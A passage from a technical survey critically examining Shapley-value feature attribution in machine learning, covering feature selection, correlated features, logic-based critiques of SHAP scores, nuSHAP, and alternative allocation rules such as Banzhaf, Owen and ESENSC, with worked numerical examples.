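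Fryer and colleagues examine another common use, feature selection, in which an analyst keeps only the features with the highest Shapley values. Here v(S) measures how well a model performs with the features in S. One of their toy games resembles a shared taxi. Three passengers live along one route, and the fares to their homes are $3, $7 and $10. A coalition's value is the fare to its most distant member's home.

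The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. This is a reasonable way to split the bill, because all three share the first $3, the second and third share the next $4, and the third pays the last $3. But if the players are features and the fares measure performance, the third feature achieves the full 10 alone. The other two add nothing once it is present, yet together they get 40% of the credit.

In that game the best feature at least comes first. In another, the ranking itself leads to a bad choice:

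| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| {1} | 0 |
| {2}, {3} or {2, 3} | 7 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3} | 10 |

Feature 1 adds 0 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second or third, so its Shapley value is (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable and split the remaining 8, so each gets 4. An analyst who keeps the two features with the highest Shapley values gets a model worth 7, but feature 1 with either of the others would be worth 10. A third of the weight in feature 1's average goes to the 0 it adds when it enters first, which is irrelevant to someone choosing a pair.

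Fryer and colleagues found similar problems in simulated data. In one test, the outcome was the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature was the same sum plus separate noise. The fourth feature adds no information once the other three are known. With R² as the value function, it got 0.26, compared with 0.16 for each of the others. It also ranked first by the average size of its SHAP values. SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to a model's loss, gave the fourth feature 1 and the others 4 each.

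All three methods use the same allocation rule and so satisfy the same axioms in their own games, but their attributions differ because the games differ. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms don't guarantee that Shapley values are suitable for feature selection, and that the choice of game determines whether they are relevant to a task. SAGE also ranked feature 1 last in a simulation modelled on the game in the table.

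### Correlated features

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider the axioms from a statistical perspective, since they want to measure how important a feature is across a population. They compare Shapley values with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which is the increase in the lowest achievable mean squared prediction error when that feature is left out. Their Shapley values average this kind of increase over all subsets of features.

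The following table applies their formulas to ten features, each with variance 1. It gives the importance of X₁ when the features are independent and when all ten are exact copies of each other.

| Outcome, apart from noise | Features | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3X₁ | Independent | 9 | 9 |
| 3X₁ | Copies | 0 | 0.9 |
| (X₂ + … + X₁₀)/3 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| (X₂ + … + X₁₀)/3 | Copies | 0 | 0.9 |

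(For the last row, the formula that Verdinelli and Wasserman print would give about 11, more than the total of 9 to be shared. Their own definition gives 0.9.)

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. When features are copies of each other, the Shapley value shrinks for a feature that the formula uses and becomes positive for one that it doesn't. They reject the suggestion, which they attribute to earlier papers, that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features by sharing the credit. However, the two rows with copies describe identical data, because both formulas equal three times the common value, so no method that relies on the data alone could distinguish them. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the right answer here is a matter of opinion, and they would prefer to say that the importance of X₁ can't be estimated.

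Their objections to the axioms don't depend on such extreme cases. They see no reason to care how an importance measure behaves on every subset of features when most subsets make poor models. They also doubt that importance should be additive when features interact. Finally, they question what a Shapley value means. A LOCO value of 7.2 means the error rises by 7.2 without the feature, whereas a Shapley value is an average over many such comparisons.

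Verdinelli and Wasserman propose their own axioms. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the true regression function doesn't depend on the feature, it should not depend on correlations between that feature and the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. A version of LOCO that treats the feature as independent of the rest satisfies all three. But computing it requires estimating the regression function for combinations of values that rarely occur, which introduces a different bias. They call this a "Faustian bargain", and the marginal value function involves the same trade-off. They recommend a rescaled LOCO instead, although it doesn't fully satisfy their axioms.

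Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, reply that whether correlation distorts importance depends on the goal. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry overlapping information about its price. Someone interested in what each contributes uniquely would want to discount both, while someone interested in predictive usefulness would not. They replace the lists of axioms with the minimal requirement that a feature has zero importance exactly when it gives no information about the outcome beyond what the other features give. Shapley values based on conditional distributions do not meet this requirement. The requirement assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't settle how to treat a feature that is a copy of another.

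### Restating the axioms for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi close the gap between the game and the model by stating their axioms in terms of f instead of v. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the four familiar axioms, including Integrated Gradients. To single out the baseline method, they add two requirements. Attributions must not depend on the features' units, and if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution, which is called demand monotonicity.

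The conditional value function can violate demand monotonicity badly. Their example is f(x, y) = 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but the attribution of y falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because the attribution of y mostly reflects what y reveals about x. If y = 0, then x must be 1 and the prediction is high, whereas y = 1 leaves x uncertain.

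Sundararajan and Najmi prove uniqueness by converting attribution into a cost-sharing problem. They first shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, which they can do by adding and subtracting a steep enough linear function. By linearity, the attributions are the difference between two sets of cost shares. Friedman and Moulin had already proved that only one cost-sharing method satisfies the axioms.

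This repairs one step of the original argument, since the premises now concern the model that the reader wants to understand. But the result depends on the added axiom. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality makes Integrated Gradients the unique method, and fairness gives no reason to prefer one axiom over the other. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features.

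### Predictable behaviour

The axioms also have a more modest defence that doesn't rely on fairness. *Asymmetric Shapley values* describes the "theoretical control" they offer as desirable in many applications. Even if no axiom is compelling as a principle of explanation, a method that satisfies known rules is easier to check, and its users can predict how it will behave.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* considers models with several outputs, such as one probability for each class. It shows that extending the four axioms directly to several outputs forces a separate Shapley attribution for each output, so any joint attribution in which the outputs influence each other must break at least one axiom. Additivity also provides a simple check. Class probabilities always add up to 1, so the attributions of any one feature must add up to 0 over all the classes. If they don't,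 the software's result is wrong or approximate.

Predictability is a good reason to prefer a method with known properties to one without them, but it doesn't single out the Shapley value. Crediting features in one fixed order is equally predictable and violates only the symmetry axiom. Predictability is also lost if software applies the Shapley value to parts of a model instead of the whole. Sundararajan and Najmi make this criticism of Deep SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee that works through a neural network layer by layer. For the model x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. A program that works in stages and multiplies x₁ by x₂ first gives 1/4 each to x₁ and x₂, and 1/2 to x₃. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, it gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 each to x₂ and x₃.

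## Do SHAP scores mislead because of their value function?

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, who study logic-based explanations of models, have argued since 2023 that Shapley attributions, which they call SHAP scores, can be wrong about which features matter even when they are computed exactly. They accept Shapley's allocation rule and blame the value function. They assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which makes the uniform, marginal and conditional value functions identical. Their criticism therefore applies to both sides of the dispute over dependent features.

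### Sufficient sets and relevant features

Their test of importance comes from logic. A set S of features is sufficient for a prediction if every input that shares the explained input's values on S gets the same prediction:

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with zₛ = xₛ

For numerical outputs, f(z) may differ from f(x) by up to a chosen tolerance δ. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

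*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk (Marques-Silva, 2026), uses a decision tree with four binary features. If x₁ = 1, the tree returns x₃. If x₁ = 0, it returns 1 when x₂ = 1, and x₄ when x₂ = 0. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the prediction is 1. Features 1 and 4 together guarantee it, and so do features 3 and 4, but no single feature does. The abductive explanations are therefore {1, 4} and {3, 4}, and feature 2, which is in neither, is irrelevant.

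A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing their values, and no others, could change the prediction. In the tree, these sets are {4} and {1, 3}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, and any feature that appears in an explanation of one kind also appears in an explanation of the other. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use this to argue that an irrelevant feature should get no credit, because it is never necessary either to keep the prediction or to change it.

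The SHAP scores of the four features are about 0.04, −0.08, 0.13 and 0.29. The irrelevant second feature has a larger absolute score than the relevant first one.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a starker example with two binary features. If x₁ = 1, the model returns 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where feature 1 alone fixes the prediction and feature 2 is irrelevant.

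| Known features | Matching inputs | Outputs | Average, v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it enters first and −1/4 if it enters second, so its SHAP score is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its score is 1/4.

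It is easy to construct more examples like this. Keep the output at 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and let a be the output for (0, 0) and b the output for (0, 1). The scores are then

φ₁ = (4 − a − 3b)/8 and φ₂ = (b − a)/8

Any a and b with a + 3b = 4 give feature 1 a score of 0, and feature 2 then has a nonzero score unless the model is constant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, derives equivalent formulas and concludes that there are arbitrarily many such classifiers. In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attribute such cases to averaging over parts of the input space that they consider uninteresting for the prediction, so someone who controls the model's outputs there can control the scores.

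One might suspect that the problem comes from models whose outputs jump. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, answer this with a Lipschitz-continuous model, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Both features range from 0 to 2, the input is again (1, 1), and the output is exactly 1 whenever x₁ = 1. With their chosen parameter, α = 1/4, the averages are the same as in the table above, so the scores are again 0 and 1/4. (They print averages of 1/2 and 3/2 in place of 3/4 and 5/4, but those belong to α = 1/2.)

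Huang and Marques-Silva also examined decision trees published by other people. They counted the inputs for which at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree for recognising ripe fruit. For decision diagrams they built from five public datasets, it happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs they tested.

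### A value function based on sufficiency

If the value function is the only fault, replacing it should be enough. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* lists properties that a replacement should have:

- Compliance with relevance: a feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.
- Value independence: relabelling the model's outputs leaves the scores unchanged, provided that no other output becomes equal to the explained one.
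- Numerical neutrality: the value function also works for models whose outputs are categories rather than numbers.

The average prediction has none of these properties. The proposed replacement has all of them:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature model, {1} and {1, 2} have the value 1 and the other two coalitions have the value 0, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the four-feature tree, a coalition has the value 1 if it contains feature 4 and at least one of features 1 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Feature 4 scores 2/3, features 1 and 3 score 1/6 each, and feature 2 scores 0.

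Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel. A feature gets a positive score only if it makes some insufficient set sufficient, which it can do exactly when it belongs to an abductive explanation. This value function defines a simple game, the kind used to study voting.

Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores stay the same if v(S) is instead defined as 1 when changing the features in S could change the prediction. The scores therefore describe both which features keep the prediction the same and which could change it. But the new scores are harder to compute than SHAP scores. For one class of Boolean circuits, fast algorithms can compute exact SHAP scores, whereas computing the new scores is NP-hard.

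A milder change defines v(S) as the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction as the explained one. In the two-feature model, this gives scores of 1/2 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues added this option to the SHAP software and tested it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version never did.

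The milder version offers no guarantee, as Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge. The four-feature tree returns only 0 or 1, so the share of inputs with prediction 1 equals the average prediction, and feature 2 still outranks feature 1. The milder version does work on the two-feature model, where explaining "is the output 1?" instead of the output itself gives feature 2 no credit. The averaging and the allocation rule are unchanged, so part of the trouble there comes from the quantity being explained. Some of the critics' other examples average class labels, such as 0, 1, 4 and 7, as if they were amounts. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this by explaining the probability of one class.

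### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

The same team wrote nuSHAP, a program that estimates the sufficiency-based scores by sampling random orders of the features. For complex models, checking sufficiency over every possible input takes too long, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. It treats S as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on S also gets the same prediction.

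Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the rows that SHAP generated and gave nuSHAP the same ones. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues repeats the results.

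They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap. If A₁ is 1 when both rankings have the same top feature and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the share of features common to both top twos, and so on down to the top five, their settings give

overlap = A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + A₄/16 + A₅/32

The weights add up to about 0.97, so two identical rankings have an overlap of about 0.97. With four features, as in the iris dataset, the maximum is about 0.94. The table gives the published means, with SHAP's features ranked by absolute score, next to the overlap expected from random rankings under this formula.

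| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

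Both papers' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools fits MNIST and nearly fits coil2000, but the mean overlaps for the other datasets are well above chance, and the iris mean is about nine-tenths of the maximum. The overlap can't reach 1 under this formula, though *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* calls it surprising that it never does. Identical rankings would produce overlaps of 0.94 for iris and 0.97 for mux6, which are the highest values reported for those datasets.

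Some of the disagreement also comes from how the tools order features. When the team ranked SHAP's features from most positive to most negative instead of by absolute score, the mean overlap for dna fell from 0.43 to 0.17. nuSHAP's scores are never negative, so none of them corresponds to a strongly negative SHAP score. nuSHAP also gives 0 to every feature that is irrelevant in the sample, so these features tie and their order is arbitrary.

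The samples also differed in how much of the input space they covered. The corral and mux6 samples each contained nearly all 64 possible inputs, so the disagreement there mostly reflects the two value functions. The MNIST sample used about 2,900 rows to represent all possible 784-pixel images.

A small sample can make nuSHAP credit features that the model does not use. Marques-Silva's talk includes a sample of seven rows with four binary features, in which the prediction equals x₁ in every row. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both {1} and {2, 4} are minimal sufficient sets in this sample, because no row with prediction 0 has x₂ = x₄ = 1. nuSHAP therefore gives 2/3 to feature 1 and 1/6 each to features 2 and 4. If the model is f(x) = x₁, which fits every row, the correct sufficiency scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. Adding the row (0, 1, 1, 1), with prediction 0, would correct the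 scores.

Marques-Silva and colleagues say that such explanations are accurate about the data but not necessarily about the model. So their claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead holds only for the sample it uses.

### What does a score of zero mean?

In these papers, a score is "misleading" if it fails to comply with relevance. By this definition, SHAP scores mislead in the examples and sufficiency scores never can. But readers need to know whether SHAP scores would lead them to believe something false about the model.

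SHAP scores divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In the two-feature model, that difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Using each possible input as a baseline shows where the zero comes from.

| Baseline | Its output | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Average** | **3/4** | **0, 1/4** |

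Having x₁ = 1 raises the output compared with (0, 0) and lowers it compared with (0, 1), and the two effects cancel. The zero is correct as an average, but the critics are right that it can mislead people into thinking feature 1 had no effect. The null player axiom gives a feature with no effect a score of 0, but it doesn't imply the converse.

The credit for irrelevant features is easier to defend. The meningitis tree predicts class 1 for one patient who has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its score is −0.14, while two relevant features score only 0.04 each. For some other patients, the presence of petechiae alone is sufficient for class 1. So if the other features are unknown, learning that a patient has no petechiae makes class 1 less likely. The negative score reflects this, and it doesn't mean that the absence of petechiae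 helped produce the prediction.

Cancellation also weakens the claim that the value function is solely to blame. Keeping the average prediction as the value function but averaging the absolute sizes of the contributions gives both features in the two-feature model a score of 1/4. This removes feature 1's zero score, although the attributions no longer add up to the difference being explained. Feature 2 still gets credit, so that part of the problem does come from the value function.

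### The critics' answers to objections

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* considers the objection that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that if a score gives nothing to a decisive feature and the largest share to an irrelevant one, they can't see any meaning it could have that wouldn't mislead people. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva assume the everyday meaning of "influence", which Štrumbelj and Kononenko didn't formally define.

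This reply works against loose descriptions of SHAP scores as measures of influence or importance, but not against the narrower description of them as shares of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The scores in the examples fit that narrower description. Marques-Silva himself notes in his talk that Shapley values have "no immediate relationship" with abductive explanations.

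Huang and Marques-Silva respond to the objection that their examples are artificial by arguing that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and they also cite the published trees as practical evidence. They leave open whether there are families of models for which SHAP scores always comply with relevance.

He and Shaposhnik (2025), quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its wide use and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They also reject the suggestion that domain experts should check SHAP's results, because experts can easily make mistakes about complex models.

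Another objection is that other value functions might avoid the problem. In response, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* gives a model that returns 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), features 1 and 2 get attributions of 0 and 1, although feature 1 again determines the prediction. But with the baseline (0, 1), the attributions are −1 and 0, which correctly identifies feature 1 as the reason the output is 1 rather than 2.

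Létoffé and colleagues also claim that the baseline method is well defined only if every feature is binary and the baseline is the opposite of the input. Their proof shows only that baseline attributions are a poor guide to sufficiency. The attributions use only the model's outputs for mixtures of the input and the baseline, so outputs for other inputs can change which sets are sufficient without changing the attributions. The attributions are still well defined for any baseline.

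### What the sufficiency scores leave out

The sufficiency scores don't show how much a feature changes the output. In the earlier example f(x) = 100x₁ + x₂, the baseline Shapley values for the input (1, 1) were 100 and 1. If the features are binary and sufficiency requires exactly the same output, only the two together are sufficient, and each gets 1/2. A tolerance changes this abruptly:

| Tolerance δ | Minimal sufficient sets | Scores |
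|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | {1, 2} | 1/2, 1/2 |
| From 1 to below 100 | {1} | 1, 0 |
| From 100 to below 101 | {1}, {2} | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 101 or more | The empty set | 0, 0 |

In the critics' own two-feature example, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets δ = 0.5 and lists {1} as the only abductive explanation. But 3/2 is within 0.5 of 1, so {2} is also sufficient, and each feature would get a score of 1/2. The 2026 overview requires equal outputs, which does give feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

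Scores that satisfy value independence cannot reflect the size of changes in the output. If a model that predicts prices in dollars is changed to predict them in cents, this only relabels the outputs, so the scores must stay the same. An attribution measured in units of the output would be 100 times larger.

Sufficiency also depends on every possible combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose season and temperature always agree in the bike example, where the model uses only temperature. Temperature is sufficient and season is not, but only because a cold summer day counts as a possible input. If the definition covered only days that occur, each feature would be sufficient alone and get a score of 1/2, even though the model ignores season.

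One unusual output can also have a large effect, because a single different prediction is enough to make a set of features insufficient. The same output would hardly change an average over thousands of inputs. If every feature could change the prediction by itself, only the full set of n features would be sufficient, and each feature would get 1/n regardless of how often it changed the prediction.

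## Would another power index divide the credit better?

The disputes so far have mostly been about the value function v. An analyst can also keep v fixed and change the allocation rule. Game theorists have proposed many rules besides Shapley's, often as power indices, which measure how much influence each member of a voting body has.

The small model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂ provides a game for comparing power indices. For the input (1, 1), with absent features set to 0, feature 1 is worth 4 alone, feature 2 is worth 2 alone, and the two are worth 10 together. Their Shapley values are 6 and 4.

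### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Owen values

The simplest rule removes one feature from the full set and records the change:

γᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

This leave-one-out value is 10 − 2 = 8 for feature 1 and 10 − 4 = 6 for feature 2. They add up to 14 because each feature gets the whole joint term. If either of two features alone is enough to produce the output, the rule gives both zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example of (1 OR 1).

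The Banzhaf value comes from the lawyer John Banzhaf's 1965 work on weighted voting. It averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other features, with equal weights:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the small model, this again gives 6 and 4. The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only in how they treat interactions among three or more features. If k features produce a surplus together, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/k of it, and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(k − 1). For a product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zeros, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the prediction unassigned. For a product of ten such features, they leave 98% unassigned.

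The Owen value, from 1977, averages only over orders in which the members of each group enter one after another. In the bike example with the conditional value function, adding a copy of the season column lowered the temperature's Shapley value from 0.3 to about 0.23. If we put the season column and its copy in one group and the temperature in another, the temperature enters either before both columns, adding 0.5, or after both, adding 0.1. Its Owen value is the average of the two, which is 0.3 again. The season column and its copy get 0.1 each, which adds up to the season's original 0.2.

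Grouping can therefore undo the effect of a redundant feature without any change to v. But someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can give different credit to features that v treats alike. If any one of three features is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them are put in a group, each of those two gets 1/4 and the third gets 1/2.

*Dimensions of Power*, a guide by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (August 2026), checks these rules against a list of formal principles. The table shows some of the results.

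| Rule | Scores add up to the total | Interchangeable features get equal scores | Null players get 0 | Sign always matches the effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owen | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A rule passes the test in the last column if a feature's score is positive when removing the feature from the full set lowers v, zero when removing it leaves v unchanged, and negative when removing it raises v. Leave-one-out passes by definition. The Shapley value fails in a three-player game where {1} and {2, 3} have the value 1 and every other coalition has the value 0. Removing player 1 from the full set raises the value from 0 to 1, but all three Shapley values are 0. All four rules would pass if adding a feature always raised v, but features often lower a prediction.

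Naudot and colleagues conclude that no index is best for every purpose. They illustrate this with a fraud detector that uses a mismatched location, a foreign internet address and a VPN connection as signs of a stolen account. An analyst who wants to know how much these three signals contribute together can treat them as one player. The Owen value also takes the grouping into account, but it gives each signal its own score.

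They also consider an index that scores the number of known features instead of the features themselves. It measures how much v rises on average when a coalition grows by one member. In the small model, knowing one feature adds 3 on average and knowing the other as well adds 7 more, so a large part of the output depends on having both.

### Random orders and shared interactions

Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values generally don't add up to the total. The two families of rules that Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend always do.

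The Weber set contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of entry, with any chosen probability for each order. If feature 1 of the small model enters first with probability p, the attributions are

φ₁ = 4p + 8(1 − p) and φ₂ = 6p + 2(1 − p)

The attributions range from (8, 2) to (4, 6), and p = 1/2 gives the Shapley values. The Shapley value assigns all orders equal probability, which is the distribution with the highest entropy, so it favors none of them.

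Il Idrissi and colleagues state that no other distribution gives the Shapley values. This is true for up to three features but not for four. If we keep only the orders a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c for each pair {a, b} that could enter first, 12 of the 24 orders remain. Averaging over these 12 with equal probabilities gives the Shapley values of every four-player game.

The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Feige and Rowat use only orders in which causes enter before their effects, and they also belong to the Weber set. In the bike example, only the order with season first remains, so the asymmetric values match Rozenfeld's attributions of 0.1 for temperature and 0.4 for season.

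The Harsanyi set contains the rules that divide interactions. The interaction of a set A, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of v(A) that no smaller set accounts for:

d(A) = Σ over B ⊆ A of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B)

In the small model, the dividends are the three pieces from the uniqueness proof: 4 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 and 4 for the pair. A rule in the Harsanyi set splits each dividend among the features in its group, using any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The Shapley value uses equal weights.

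Every random-order rule is also an interaction-sharing rule. An interaction appears only when the last member of its set enters, so each member's share is its probability of entering last. The reverse isn't true. For example, an interaction-sharing rule could give the whole interaction of features 1 and 2 to feature 1, that of 2 and 3 to feature 2, and that of 3 and 1 to feature 3. A random-order rule could do this only if 1 always entered after 2, 2 after 3, and 3 after 1, which is impossible.

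With the marginal value function, the season is a null player, so every rule in either family gives it 0. With the conditional one, its share can be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on the rule. This fits the view of Il Idrissi and colleagues that the choice of value function matters more than the choice of rule, though the rule can still matter a great deal.

### Proportional rules

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a rule by Herin and colleagues, proportional marginal effects, which shows how much a different rule can change the attributions. Here v(S) is the share of the variance in the model's output that the features in S explain, so the attributions describe the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. In the bike example, temperature explains all the variance and season alone explains 64% of it, so the Shapley values are 0.68 for temperature and 0.32 for season.

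With two features, the proportional rule divides the total in proportion to the loss from removing each one. Removing the temperature loses 36% of the variance and removing the season loses nothing, so the temperature gets 1 and the season gets 0. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which f = X₁ + X₂, all features have variance 1, and an unused feature X₃ has correlation ρ with X₁. The Shapley value of X₃ is ρ²/4, and its proportional marginal effect is 0.

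These results qualify the claim that an allocation rule can't correct a badly chosen value function. If the fault is that an unused feature gets credit, a different rule can remove that credit without changing v. But if season and temperature always agreed, removing either one would lose nothing, so the proportion would be 0/0 and the rule would need a further convention to divide the total.

Proportional rules also require contributions of the same sign. Variances meet this requirement because they are never negative, but contributions to a prediction may not, because a feature can lower it. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives a game with v(1) = −3, v(2) = 2 and v(12) = 1. Dividing the total of 1 in proportion to −3 and 2 gives feature 1 a score of 3 and feature 2 a score of −2, although feature 1 lowers the output and feature 2 raises it. The Shapley values are −2 and 3,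 which match the directions of these effects.

### A rule for large numbers of features

Hiraki and colleagues propose ESENSC, a low-cost rule from March 2026, as an alternative to SHAP. It looks only at what a feature adds when it enters first and when it enters last:

bᵢ = ½ [ v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ]

These scores may not add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the rule divides any shortfall or excess equally among the features that change the value in at least one of those two positions. The rule needs 2n + 2 coalition values, which for 20 features is 42 instead of 1,048,576.

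ESENSC gives exactly the Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features, but the two can differ when there are larger interactions. For f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ + x₄, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three features and 1 for the fourth. ESENSC gives 0.375 to each of the first three and 0.875 to the fourth, so the fourth feature loses credit because of an interaction it isn't part of.

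ESENSC can also be undefined. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least two of four warning signs are present, and all four are present. No sign changes the output when it enters first or last, so ESENSC has no features to divide the total among. The Shapley value of each sign is 1/4.

Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on a neural network and on boosted trees that predict California house prices. They added columns of random noise to the eight original features. With up to 16 features, they could compute exact Shapley values, and ESENSC's values were closer to these than Kernel SHAP's were. Since the added columns had no real relation to prices, the test provides little evidence about models with many strong interactions among their features.

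They also prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms when there are four or more features. The Shapley value satisfies all but information parsimony, which allows at most 2n + 2 coalition values to affect the attributions for n features. This axiom limits computation, and the limit is exactly the number of values ESENSC uses. It gives no reason to think that the resulting scores describe the model better.

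### Learning the weights

For most models, some coalition sizes are also more informative about a prediction than others. Let Δₖ be the average amount that one of the model's n features adds to coalitions of k − 1 other features. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ₁ to Δₙ, and leave-one-out is Δₙ. *WeightedSHAP* replaces the equal weights with the weights that do best on a measure the user chooses.

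Under the measure used in its experiments, a ranking scores better when its top features quickly recover the prediction. The measure adds features in order of absolute attribution and sums the gaps between f(x) and the conditional expectation at each step. The software chose from 13 sets of weights, including those for Shapley and leave-one-out.

In a simulation with a linear model and 100 features, where each pair of features had a correlation of 0.6, the total gap was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 1.65 for the Shapley value. Leave-one-out had the largest estimation error, at 9.23, compared with 7.90 for WeightedSHAP and 6.16 for the Shapley value. On eight real datasets, features chosen by WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions faster than those chosen by the Shapley value.

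Part of this advantage is built in, because WeightedSHAP can choose equal weights, which give the Shapley value, and so can't do worse than the Shapley value on the measure it optimises. Its top features also predicted actual outcomes more accurately, but this is closely related to recovering the model's predictions. The paper acknowledges that researchers have no agreed measure of a good attribution.

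Learning the weights also makes the attributions less predictable. Any fixed set of weights satisfies additivity, but if the software selects different weights for two models and for their sum, the attributions for the sum need not equal the sum of the two models' attributions.

### Four measures of voting power

Game theorists designed many power indices for simple games. The sufficiency value function defines such a game, in which a set of features wins if knowing their values guarantees the prediction.

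Suppose a model returns 1 if x₁ = 1, or if x₂ = 1 and at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal winning sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. A committee has the same winning coalitions if its members have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes and a motion needs 3 votes to pass. Four well-known indices measure power in such a game:

- Shapley–Shubik (1954): the probability that a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the players enter in random order. This is the Shapley value of the game.
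- Banzhaf (1965): the share of coalitions of the other players that a player turns from losing to winning. The normalised version scales the scores to add up to 1.
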